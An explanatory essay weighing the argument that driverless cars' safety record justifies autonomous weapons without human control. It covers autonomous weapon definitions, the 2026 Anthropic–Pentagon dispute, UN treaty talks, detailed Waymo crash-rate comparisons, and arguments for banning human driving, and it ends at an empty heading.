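# The self-driving car safety analogy for lethal autonomous weapons and where it breaks

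## What is the argument from driverless cars to autonomous weapons?

The self-driving car safety analogy is an argument against laws that require human control over lethal force. If driverless cars crash less than people do, a law that requires a human driver leads to more deaths. Some writers apply the same reasoning to war and argue that if autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians by mistake than soldiers do, a law that requires a person to control each attack also leads to more deaths. The comparison dates from at least 2015. It returned in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic fell out with the US military over such weapons and diplomats in Geneva tried, without success, to open negotiations on a treaty about them.

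### Autonomous weapons and human control

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on these weapons, says in the ChinaTalk interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that around 40 militaries have deployed them since the early 1980s. One of his examples is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships. When more missiles approach than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm, and the gun then finds and shoots down the missiles by itself.

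A drone that hunts people is a harder case. Soldiers launch it towards an area where they expect the enemy. Its camera feeds images to a classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. The drone attacks a person whom the classifier labels an enemy fighter. Horowitz describes a weapon of this design that looks for Russian tanks. Some weapons in Ukraine come close to this design. A drone called the Bumblebee can carry out an attack alone once a human has selected the target, according to *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, an explainer from the AI publication Transformer. Other Ukrainian drones finish the last kilometre on their own if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Drones that strike independently are rarer. Activists say armies have used them in a few instances but not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*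 (2026).

A gun that defends a warship against missiles can identify its targets much more easily than a drone that attacks people. Almost anything that flies at a warship at the speed of a missile is a missile, but a man in a field may be a fighter, a farmer, or a fighter trying to surrender.

Discussions of these weapons usually focus on the human operator's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack; with a human on the loop, a person can watch the weapon and stop it; and with a human out of the loop, nobody approves attacks or supervises the weapon. A ship's crew watching its Phalanx is on the loop, and more than 30 countries defend ships, vehicles and bases with similar supervised weapons, according to the World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'*. When a hunting drone loses its radio link, its operator is out of the loop.

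The labels are hard to apply in practice. A pilot might fire a missile at a place where they believe there is an enemy radar, and the missile then turns on its own seeker and homes in. A person chose the target, but nobody supervises the missile after launch, and Horowitz points out that the radar might be on the roof of a school. Partly because of such cases, many states and campaigners prefer a standard called meaningful human control, under which people keep real, informed control over the use of lethal force. An officer who approves a hundred targets in a few minutes is in the loop but hardly has that kind of control.

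Two rules of war matter throughout. Distinction forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects, and proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows. Each premise raises questions of its own.

1. Machines can make fewer errors than people at the task. Crash records test this for cars. For weapons there is the further question of whether a good record survives an enemy who is trying to defeat the machine.
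2. Evidence can show that they do. This turns on how much testing it would take to show that a weapon errs less than a soldier, and on whether outsiders can check how the machines perform in use.
3. Fewer errors per act means fewer deaths overall. This fails if safer machines lead to enough extra driving and extra strikes.
4. The deaths are morally comparable. Here the doubts concern whether an intended killing is comparable with an accidental road death (the philosopher Robert Sparrow is a leading critic on this point), who bears the risk once the driver or the soldier is gone, and who decides in advance whose lives to risk.
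5. No other option does as well. This depends on which human and which alternative one compares with the machine, and on whether a human supervisor prevents errors or adds them.

The conclusion is that more people die under a human-control mandate, a rule that requires a person to drive the car, or to decide on or control each attack.

To illustrate the argument with invented figures, suppose that soldiers kill 40 civilians by mistake in 1,000 engagements, each a decision to attack a target and the attack that follows, and that an autonomous weapon would kill 20. A rule that keeps soldiers in charge would then lead to 20 more deaths. But if commanders who have the weapon order 2,000 engagements, it would kill 40, as many as the soldiers. And if soldiers with a better targeting aid would kill only 15 in 1,000 engagements, the rule would lead to no extra deaths, because the safest option keeps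 a human in control.

An "error" here is most naturally a wrongful engagement, meaning an attack on a person or object that is not a lawful target. Some of these errors turn on questions of fact, such as the World Economic Forum article's example of whether a person is holding a rifle or a rake. A machine might one day answer such questions correctly more often than a soldier. How many civilian deaths are proportionate to the destruction of a target is a matter of judgment, with no agreed correct answer against which to score a machine. Driverless cars rarely face questions of this second kind. Even a very low error rate for the hunting drone would therefore be much better evidence of its ability to distinguish lawful targets than of its ability to judge proportionality.

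A person could also accept all five premises and still favour a mandate, because they may think the rule is justified even if more people die as a result. The World Economic Forum article raises a similar question, which is whether humans should make some decisions in war even if machines could make them equally well.

### Arkin's case for machines that obey the law

The best-known defence of the first premise is older than the comparison with cars. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, set it out in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* and in later articles. He claimed that a robot could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, not that it would behave perfectly in battle.

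Arkin's reasons are mostly about what a robot lacks. It has no need to defend itself, so when unsure it can hold its fire or move closer for a better look, where a frightened soldier would shoot first. It feels no fear or anger, and it does not want revenge for a dead friend. People under stress also tend to fit new information to what they already expect. His example was the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after mistaking it for an attacking aircraft. A robot might also combine information from many sensors faster than a person could, and it might report crimes by the soldiers beside it.

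Arkin also cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten said that they had mistreated civilians and fewer than half agreed that soldiers should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check every planned attack against rules drawn from the laws of war and block any that broke them.

The survey shows how far soldiers fall short, but not that a machine would do better. An ethical governor can only apply its rules to the output of its sensors and classifier, so if the classifier mistakes a farmer for a fighter, the governor approves the attack. A robot also lacks pity as well as fear and anger, and soldiers have refused unlawful orders out of pity. The point about self-defence is stronger, though it depends on commanders, because a drone can wait only if the people who program it accept that some enemies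 will get away. Arkin himself favoured a moratorium on deployment until the technology could meet the legal standard, and opposed an outright ban.

### Who drew the comparison with cars

In 2015 thousands of researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The journalist Evan Ackerman replied in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum with *We Should Not Ban 'Killer Robots,' and Here's Why*. One of the letter's signatories answered him in Gizmodo with *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*, which quotes long passages of his article.

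Ackerman thought nobody could stop armed robots from arriving, so the useful question was whether they could do better than armed humans. He wrote that nobody should expect a driverless car to be safe all the time, but that you are better off letting it drive if it is "(say) 5 percent more likely to keep you safe". Armed robots might pass the same test. If they could reduce casualties, he asked, are people not obliged to develop them?

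The 5 percent figure was an illustration, and Ackerman supported his claim about weapons with a belief about the future, although the argument needs data. He also described the task narrowly. He wrote that a robot could use its sensors to tell whether a target has a weapon, whether the weapon is pointed at the robot, whether it has been fired and whether the robot has been hit. These checks suit a sentry under attack, but they would help the hunting drone very little, since it looks for people who may not have noticed it. Gizmodo's reply objected that the letter covered only weapons beyond meaningful human control, while Ackerman was thinking of robots that kept within their programming and still had people in the loop. On that reading, the two sides were partly arguing about different weapons.

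The World Economic Forum article followed in 2017, after a further open letter to the UN, this time from the heads of robotics and AI companies. It makes the comparison in one cautious sentence: if self-driving cars could reduce road deaths, perhaps "self-targeting weapons could reduce unnecessary killing in war". The article also compares how cars and weapons became automated. Automatic braking, lane keeping and parking arrived one at a time, so no single step marked the change from a human driver to a machine, and the article describes the same gradual change in weapons over 70 years. This makes it harder both to decide what a ban should cover and to claim that "the machine" beats "the human", since that claim assumes the two can be separated.

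By 2026 the comparison could draw on a real product. Waymo, a sister company of Google, was running taxis with no human driver, and its published figures showed fewer crashes than human drivers have. On ChinaTalk, the host, Jordan Schneider, brought up Waymo and asked Horowitz what ethical worries remain if a drone really is better than a "sleep-deprived human on their fifth cigarette". Horowitz answered that in that case the ethical arguments against autonomous weapons were not very persuasive.

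But Horowitz added the condition that a human must still be responsible and accountable for the use of force. He thinks a trained commander meets this condition by choosing to activate the weapon in a setting where the commander believes its use is legal. His answer is therefore an argument against requiring a person to approve every attack, but not against human control in general. Horowitz also expects militaries to insist on weapons that work, because an unreliable weapon endangers the troops who use it. That is a good reason to expect a Phalanx to hit missiles, but a weaker reason to expect a hunting drone to spare farmers, because a drone that kills the wrong person in a distant village does not endanger its owners in the same way.

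Transformer draws the opposite lesson from Waymo. The explainer argues that Waymo's taxis work because the company spent years collecting data from millions of miles of driving, trained its system on that data and tested it rigorously under human oversight. Even so, the taxis run only in limited, carefully mapped places. Nobody has done the equivalent for autonomous weapons, and general-purpose AI models would probably need similarly long training on battlefield data before they could pursue targets reliably. Transformer leaves open whether a weapon could ever outperform a soldier, but denies that Waymo's record is evidence that one does. It is right about this, because the record covers only one system doing one job in the places where its makers prepared it to work.

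### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Transformer explainer appeared during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted access to its Claude models. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, directed it to designate the company a supply chain risk. Hours later Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

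Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was practical. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Frontier systems here are the most capable general-purpose models of early 2026. Amodei added that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. He could therefore accept the whole argument from cars for some later weapon and still say that its first premise was false for the models his company was selling.

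Horowitz agreed with Amodei that large language models, the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT, were not ready for this use. But as far as he knew, the Pentagon had not been asking for it, so he thought the conflict was unnecessary. He also complained that the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" had no settled meaning. Schneider suspected that the talks had failed more because of domestic surveillance, the other issue in dispute.

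In its agreement, OpenAI ruled out the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, and said it would enforce this by keeping its models in data centres and off the weapons. Horowitz has some sympathy for that distinction, since a weapon that needs a constant connection cannot keep fighting once the enemy cuts that connection. Anthropic rejected the distinction, arguing that battlefield networks already link drones to data centres. OpenAI also promised a human in the loop wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the promise requires no more human control than those rules do.

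US forces still used one of Anthropic's chatbots to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to a Washington Post report summarised in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). As long as people decide on the strikes, such a tool supports decisions and is not an autonomous weapon.

In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security. It requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*). Freedberg also read the memorandum as a response to the dispute with Anthropic (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, 2026).

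### Which mandates exist

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, whose current version dates from 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it prohibits neither kind. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has never been clearly defined. Horowitz describes the directive as a process for developing and fielding weapons. He says that separate Pentagon policy and the law of war keep people involved in actual decisions to use force, because they oblige commanders to respect distinction and proportionality with any weapon. The directive is therefore not the kind of human-control mandate that the car argument attacks, since it allows a commander to activate a weapon that then picks its own targets.

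The rule may soon change. *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which Trump signed in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. No new version had appeared by late September, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Washington Post reporting.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and set out in more detail what that involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or shut it down, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The bill would also set up a repository of failures and near misses, which anyone testing the argument with data would need. But in the same draft the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies,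 and the bill's only categorical ban covers the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The international talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of arms. A group of government experts has been drafting possible rules there. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of December 2025, a lethal autonomous weapon is one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no human intervention in those tasks. The draft does not ban such weapons outright. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to secure it:

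- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- a means of deactivating the weapon in good time, or of making it destroy or disable itself
- no significant change to the mission by the weapon itself without human intervention
- use only inside a defined perimeter and only against military objects

The Phalanx could satisfy all of this, but the hunting drone might not, because the last item, read literally, excludes people as targets. The list doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Under the draft, people exercise control mostly by setting limits beforehand, much as an operator of driverless taxis decides which streets and weather they may run in. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked the group to go further by explicitly prohibiting systems that inherently lack meaningful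 human control and by restoring an earlier requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

The text became weaker in September 2026. US and Russian diplomats had a series of safeguards removed over about 15 hours behind closed doors, according to a Washington Post report summarised by NV. The Post relied on three unnamed sources and documents it had seen. The deletions included the words "predictable" and "reliable", which had evidently returned to the draft by then, and a duty to take ethical considerations into account. The diplomats also removed a provision that humans verify AI-identified targets before a strike, which was the closest the reported drafts came to a true human-control mandate. A United Nations transcript shows that the experts discussed even the order of words. The Greek delegate says that Greece prefers the original wording but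 can accept "control and human judgment", since the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough, Al-Monitor (2026) reported in the spring. Some 100 states want binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), and Israel is among those opposed. The two camps met at the convention's review conference in November, where Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed to start negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed on the last night. He works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, and his account is partisan but detailed. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen still read that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions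 and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

States agreed to work out a possible accord by 2028 but did not settle whether it would be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but conceded that it might also be seen as falling short. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any of the 128 parties can still block a binding rule when the two-year period ends.

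## Are driverless cars safer than human drivers, and would that justify banning human driving?

The argument from cars to weapons starts from the claim that driverless cars are safer than human drivers, and for one company, Waymo, the evidence for that claim is now strong. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had covered 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles on public roads with no human driver in the car or driving it remotely, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. On its safety data page, Waymo compares its record with that of people who drive in the same places. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Waymo had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

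Waymo also had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. The largest reduction was at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles and Waymo had 15. Waymo had only 48% fewer rear-end crashes, which now make up about half of its injury crashes.

### How Waymo makes the comparison

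Comparing the safety of driverless cars and human drivers requires a benchmark and a measure of exposure. The benchmark is the human crash rate, which driverless cars have to beat. Exposure is the amount of activity over which harm is counted, in this case miles driven.

Waymo builds its benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where its taxis run. It counts only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It also adjusts for where in a city its taxis drive, because busy central streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs. If the taxis drive a tenth of their miles in one district, that district's human crash rate gets a tenth of the weight in the benchmark.

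Waymo also raises the human crash count to account for unreported crashes, because US drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, whereas a federal order requires Waymo to report all of its own. Without this correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to roughly 2.6, but Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

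Counting crashes per mile can make a Waymo look twice as dangerous as a human driver with the same record. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. The police record one crash in 200 miles. If a Waymo travels 100 miles and collides with a car from outside the fleet, that is one crash in 100 Waymo miles, even though each human driver also crashed once in 100 miles. To avoid this, Waymo counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, both for its own fleet and for human drivers.

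Waymo also counts its crashes regardless of fault. A crash in which a speeding driver hits a taxi stopped at a red light counts the same as one in which the taxi runs the light. This suits a question about public health, but it means the figures measure harm rather than error. A car can lower its crash rate by braking in time for other people's mistakes. The argument about weapons is mostly about wrongful engagements, which are the weapon's own errors, and Waymo's headline figures don't separately count comparable errors by its cars.

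### Where the record stops

Every automated system has an operational design domain, the places and conditions in which it is supposed to work. Waymo's figures cover surface streets in five areas, none of which gets much snow. The company has not yet driven enough freeway miles to compare them with human driving, or enough total miles to compare deaths alone. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the human benchmark does not adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are available only as annual averages.

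The domain can also shrink at short notice. Waymo suspended its taxi service in Atlanta after its cars could not cope with floods, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). That was presumably the safe decision, but a company that can withdraw its fleet in bad conditions avoids crashes that people who still have to drive home may have.

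The taxis also get some human help. When a car encounters a situation it cannot interpret, it can contact a remote agent, who supplies information about the scene while the car keeps driving. Waymo says this service helps it expand safely, and an outside auditor found that it follows good industry practice. A drone cannot get this kind of help once the enemy has jammed its communications link.

It is harder to say how far the record applies to a new city or to next year's software. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats this as a problem for insurers, who have to price coverage before the cars arrive. Each software release changes every car in the fleet at once, whereas human drivers change slowly as a population. Jang calculated how much weight an insurer should give to a city's own crash record when estimating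 its crash rate, with the average across cities supplying the rest. Even with 116 million miles of data from four cities, the weight was between 0.12 and 0.46.

Atlanta is a partial test, since Waymo took its system there after years of driving elsewhere. In its June update, Waymo (2026) reported 86% fewer injury crashes over the first 5.4 million miles in the city, which is close to its average. Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, said in the same update that consistent results across locations strengthen the conclusions. But Atlanta is a large American city with a warm climate, so its results are a poor guide to how the system would perform in a Boston winter.

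### What other analyses found

Waymo runs the analysis on its data page itself, but it publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat it. The method has also passed peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. The website Human Progress lists the main results, which include 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists. Waymo's mileage has since grown almost fivefold and these reductions have hardly changed, so early luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

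Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies. The earlier one covered 3.8 million miles and found that Waymo's cars produced 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. The later one covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Swiss Re also compared Waymo with people driving recent models, to check whether the taxis did better only because they were new cars with modern safety equipment. The reductions barely changed, at 86% and 90%. But the counts are small. Jang reports nine property claims and two injury claims, so two more injury claims would have lowered the 92% to about 84%.

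The most useful outside study came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accounted for unreported crashes by removing trivial incidents from the automated vehicles' count instead of raising the human count. They reduced 1,692 federal reports on driverless and test vehicles, many of them duplicates, to 736 actual crashes on public roads. They then read the company's account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, setting aside the vehicle's expensive sensors and the company's fame. Only 22% of the crashes met that standard.

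Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate in the same areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. Its rate for injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own analysis. Teoh and colleagues also found that another driver ran into the Waymo in 13 of the two-vehicle rear-end crashes, while the Waymo ran into the car in front in only two.

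The two analyses agree less well city by city.

| City | Waymo: injury crashes | Teoh and colleagues: injury crashes | Teoh and colleagues: all reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 81% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 76% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 77% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | none (2 crashes in all) | 3% more (2 crashes in all) |
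| Atlanta | 87% fewer | not covered | not covered |

San Francisco shows the largest reduction in Waymo's column but, apart from Austin, the smallest in the IIHS figures for all crashes. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent rules about which crashes reach the police may explain this. The human benchmarks also differ. Waymo puts the human rate for injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Much of this gap probably comes from geography, because Waymo weights its figure towards the dense streets where its taxis mostly drive, while the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area. The IIHS figure also includes no correction for unreported crashes. Waymo's own injury rate in the city is 90% below its human benchmark and still about 47% below the lower one, even though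 the second comparison is unfair to Waymo.

The IIHS study has weaknesses of its own. The researchers had to judge subjectively which crashes a reasonable person would report, although they counted doubtful cases against the driverless cars. They relied on Waymo for the mileage and on the companies for crash descriptions. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, so slower streets may account for part of the difference. Only three crashes involved cyclists, too few to show any improvement for them.

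Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because they lower the injury rate without any better driving. A human-driven car always contains at least one person who could get hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and its airbag crashes fell by 82% too. This is good evidence against the idea that empty seats explain most of the result. Having nobody inside to hurt is also a real safety benefit, provided that empty trips do not add too much traffic.

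### Other companies' cars

This evidence is about Waymo, not driverless cars in general. When IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) appeared in July, Waymo was the only company that published its driverless mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. The federal files contain ten reportable crashes for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but without Zoox's mileage nobody can tell whether that is a good or bad record.

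Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, is the main reason not to treat Waymo as typical. It ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until October 2023, when one dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise then stopped driverless operations. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable crashes involving its driverless cars, 38 of them in 2023, and judged that the Cruise car was or may have been the main cause of 22%, compared with 16% for Waymo. An earlier study by Chen and Shladover, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), used mileage that both companies had reported to a California regulator. It found a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo, though neither had driven much more than a million miles.

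Tesla's safety is harder still to judge. The driver assistance in the cars it sells requires a person to watch the road and take over, so those cars' crash record reflects both the person and the software. Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, after the period that Teoh and colleagues studied. As of the IIHS report, no one had published the driverless mileage that outsiders would need to calculate how often those taxis crash. Waymo's record is therefore not evidence either way about whether Tesla's cars are safer than human drivers.

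*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers every company. It used a language model to classify 2,450 crashes from the federal files and examined the mix of crash types, which can be calculated without mileage data, instead of the crash rate. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that someone hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. The ratio was still low without Waymo, at 14 to 100, but the remaining data were so limited that the true figure could be as high as 45 to 100. Other companies' cars may well be as cautious as Waymo's about the car ahead, but they could still crash far more often overall.

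### Does requiring a human driver cost lives?

If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, that could support the conclusion that governments should allow them on the road, because requiring human control leads to more deaths. It could also support the more radical conclusion that governments should forbid people to drive. The analogy with weapons depends only on the first conclusion. A driving ban would correspond to a rule forbidding soldiers to choose targets themselves, and none of the writers who compare weapons with cars proposes that.

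The research organisation RAND made the best-known case for the modest conclusion. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) asked whether governments should allow driverless cars as soon as they are 10% safer than the average driver, or wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. They modelled hundreds of futures, varying how fast the cars improve, how fast people buy them and how much people drive. Waiting never reduced deaths in the long run, and in some futures it led to more than half a million extra deaths.

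RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two hypothetical futures. In the first, Americans can buy self-driving cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than human drivers. The cars improve to about 90% safer by 2035, do 80% of all driving after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, the cars arrive in 2040, nearly perfect, and people adopt them faster, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Most of the difference comes from the 20-year delay. Early cars also gather experience on the road, so the technology improves sooner.

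These totals depend on the modellers' assumptions about how fast the cars would improve, including the assumption that fast improvement requires wide use. Events since 2017 have matched neither scenario. Nobody sold millions of cars that were barely better than human drivers. Waymo ran a small fleet in a few cities, and its rider-only miles to date amount to less than a ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in a year, yet it reached an 82% reduction in injury crashes. Slow expansion within strict limits was therefore a third option, and it produced a very safe car without exposing the whole country to a mediocre one. But the same record makes further delay harder to defend, because the cars now waiting for permission improve on human drivers by much more than the 10% RAND had in mind.

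Kalra also warned that a public backlash after one bad crash could stop the whole industry and lead to more deaths than a few years' delay would. She therefore thought the right time to introduce driverless cars lay somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". Her warning was partly borne out when one crash ended Cruise's driverless service, though Waymo kept growing. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was then running a company that developed driverless vehicles, and said this had no influence on the work.) Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

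### The case for banning human driving

Sparrow and Howard (2017) go further in *When human beings are like drunk robots*. They argue that it is wrong to sell driverless cars until they are safer than human drivers, and that once they are safer for other people on the road, human driving should be illegal. Sparrow also rejects the comparison between weapons and cars, so a person can support such a ban and still oppose autonomous weapons.

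Sparrow and Howard argue that people may have a right to risk their own lives, but have a much weaker right to risk someone else's. The public accepts the danger of ordinary driving because there has been no other way to get the benefits of cars, but it does not accept drunk driving, because that danger is unnecessary. Once a machine can make the same trip more safely, all human driving becomes unnecessarily dangerous too, and human drivers are like drunk robots. Sparrow and Howard expected courts to reach this conclusion before parliaments did. An injured pedestrian could sue the driver for switching off a safer system, or the manufacturer for fitting a steering wheel at all.

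Sparrow and Howard attached the paper to *Safety Assurance for Automated Driving Systems* (2018), their submission to Australia's National Transport Commission. The commission had decided to leave ethics out of its consultation on safety rules. Sparrow and Howard replied that this was impossible, because defining "safe" requires deciding how much harm is acceptable.

Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, turn the comparison with drunk driving into a careful argument. Suppose there are two ways to reach the same end, and they are equally available, effective and affordable. If one imposes a significantly higher risk of death or injury on other people, you must use the other. They think even 5 or 10% more risk would count as significant. Drunk driving is wrong for this reason, and it stays wrong when a taxi home would be a nuisance. Human driving will therefore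 become wrong when four conditions hold:

- driverless cars are as easy to obtain as ordinary ones
- they cost about the same
- they are as good at getting people where they want to go
- they impose less risk on others

Bhargava and Berkey compare driverless cars with compulsory vaccination to get from a moral duty to a law. People who refuse a vaccine endanger others as well as themselves, and the benefit to everyone grows as more people take part. Driverless cars might work similarly, since cars that communicate can coordinate their speeds and routes. Bhargava and Berkey cite an estimate that driverless cars would save 1,100 lives a year in the United States at 10% of traffic, 9,600 at 50% and 21,700 at 90%. They conclude that the state could ban the production and sale of new human-driven cars for public roads. They find this easier to justify than compulsory vaccination because a vaccine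 puts something into a person's body and carries a small risk of a different kind from the disease, whereas a driverless car only reduces a risk that the passenger already ran.

The parallel with vaccine mandates is weaker than it first looks. In the estimate they cite, each percentage point of traffic that switches to driverless cars saves about 110 lives at the lowest level of adoption and about 240 at the highest. That increase is much less sharp than with herd immunity, where an outbreak dies out only once nearly everyone is immune. Waymo's cars got their results among human drivers, so most of the benefit does not seem to depend on universal adoption. This makes a ban less urgent than a vaccine mandate, because people who switch already protect others. It does not weaken the comparison with drunk driving, because each person who drives would still impose an avoidable risk.

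### Objections from liberty, cost and access

Many people enjoy driving, and some will see a ban as an attack on their freedom. Bhargava and Berkey reply that a drinker's enjoyment does not excuse drunk driving, and that their view still allows people to drive on private roads and racetracks. A harder problem for a ban is that the law tolerates many other avoidable risks. Governments could already save lives by lowering speed limits or fitting every car with a device that prevents speeding, but mostly they do not. Sparrow and Howard answer that a speed limiter takes something away from drivers, while automation frees them from a chore, so the public will have less sympathy for those who refuse it. This may be a good prediction about politics, but it does not show why one avoidable risk should be a crime and the other should not. Bhargava and Berkey are more consistent, because they accept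 that driving on public roads merely for pleasure is often wrong already.

Freedom also includes being able to leave when you need to. If a flood shuts down a driverless taxi service, a family cannot use it to escape. Driverless cars would then fail Bhargava and Berkey's condition that they get people where they want to go, and the argument would not apply. Bhargava and Berkey also limit their argument to Level 5 cars, which can drive anywhere with no human attention. According to IIHS, no Level 5 car exists yet. Waymo's cars are Level 4, which means they can drive themselves only under set conditions. Sparrow and Howard would accept a Level 4 car if it could handle cities and sealed country roads, which is still far more than Waymo's taxis cover.

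The most practical objection to a ban is its cost to people who own an old car, cannot afford a new one and have no bus to take. Bhargava and Berkey account for this in their principle, under which people have to accept only extra costs that are modest relative to their means. They would allow a long transition in which people could keep their cars and buy used ones, and they suggest tax credits and government buybacks to speed it up. This protects the poorest drivers at first. But if factories stop making human-driven cars, used ones will become scarcer and probably more expensive, and the people who depend on them will be hurt most unless the subsidies are generous.

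Current law bars many people from driving, including those who are blind or have certain other disabilities, and driverless cars would let them travel alone. This gain in access is a strong reason to make the cars widely available, but not a reason to ban everyone else from driving.

Requiring people to use driverless cars could also be unfair to careful drivers. Sparrow and Howard point out that a small group of young or reckless people causes most road deaths, so a machine could be safer than the average driver and still be more dangerous than most drivers. A careful person forced into such a car would take on extra risk for the benefit of others. Sparrow and Howard think governments should accept this if it saves lives overall, but they expect the problem to be brief, since a machine that is safer than the average driver will probably soon be safer than the best one. The comparison between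 Waymo's cars and people driving newer cars supports this expectation, though it does not single out careful drivers.

No jurisdiction is known to have banned human driving because machines drive more safely. Sparrow and Howard doubted that any government could win political support for an outright ban, since cars stay on the road for a decade or more and many owners are fond of them. They thought it more likely that governments would eventually require new cars to have no manual controls. The states where Waymo carries passengers currently allow both its driverless cars and human driving.

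## How much testing would show that a weapon errs less than a soldier?

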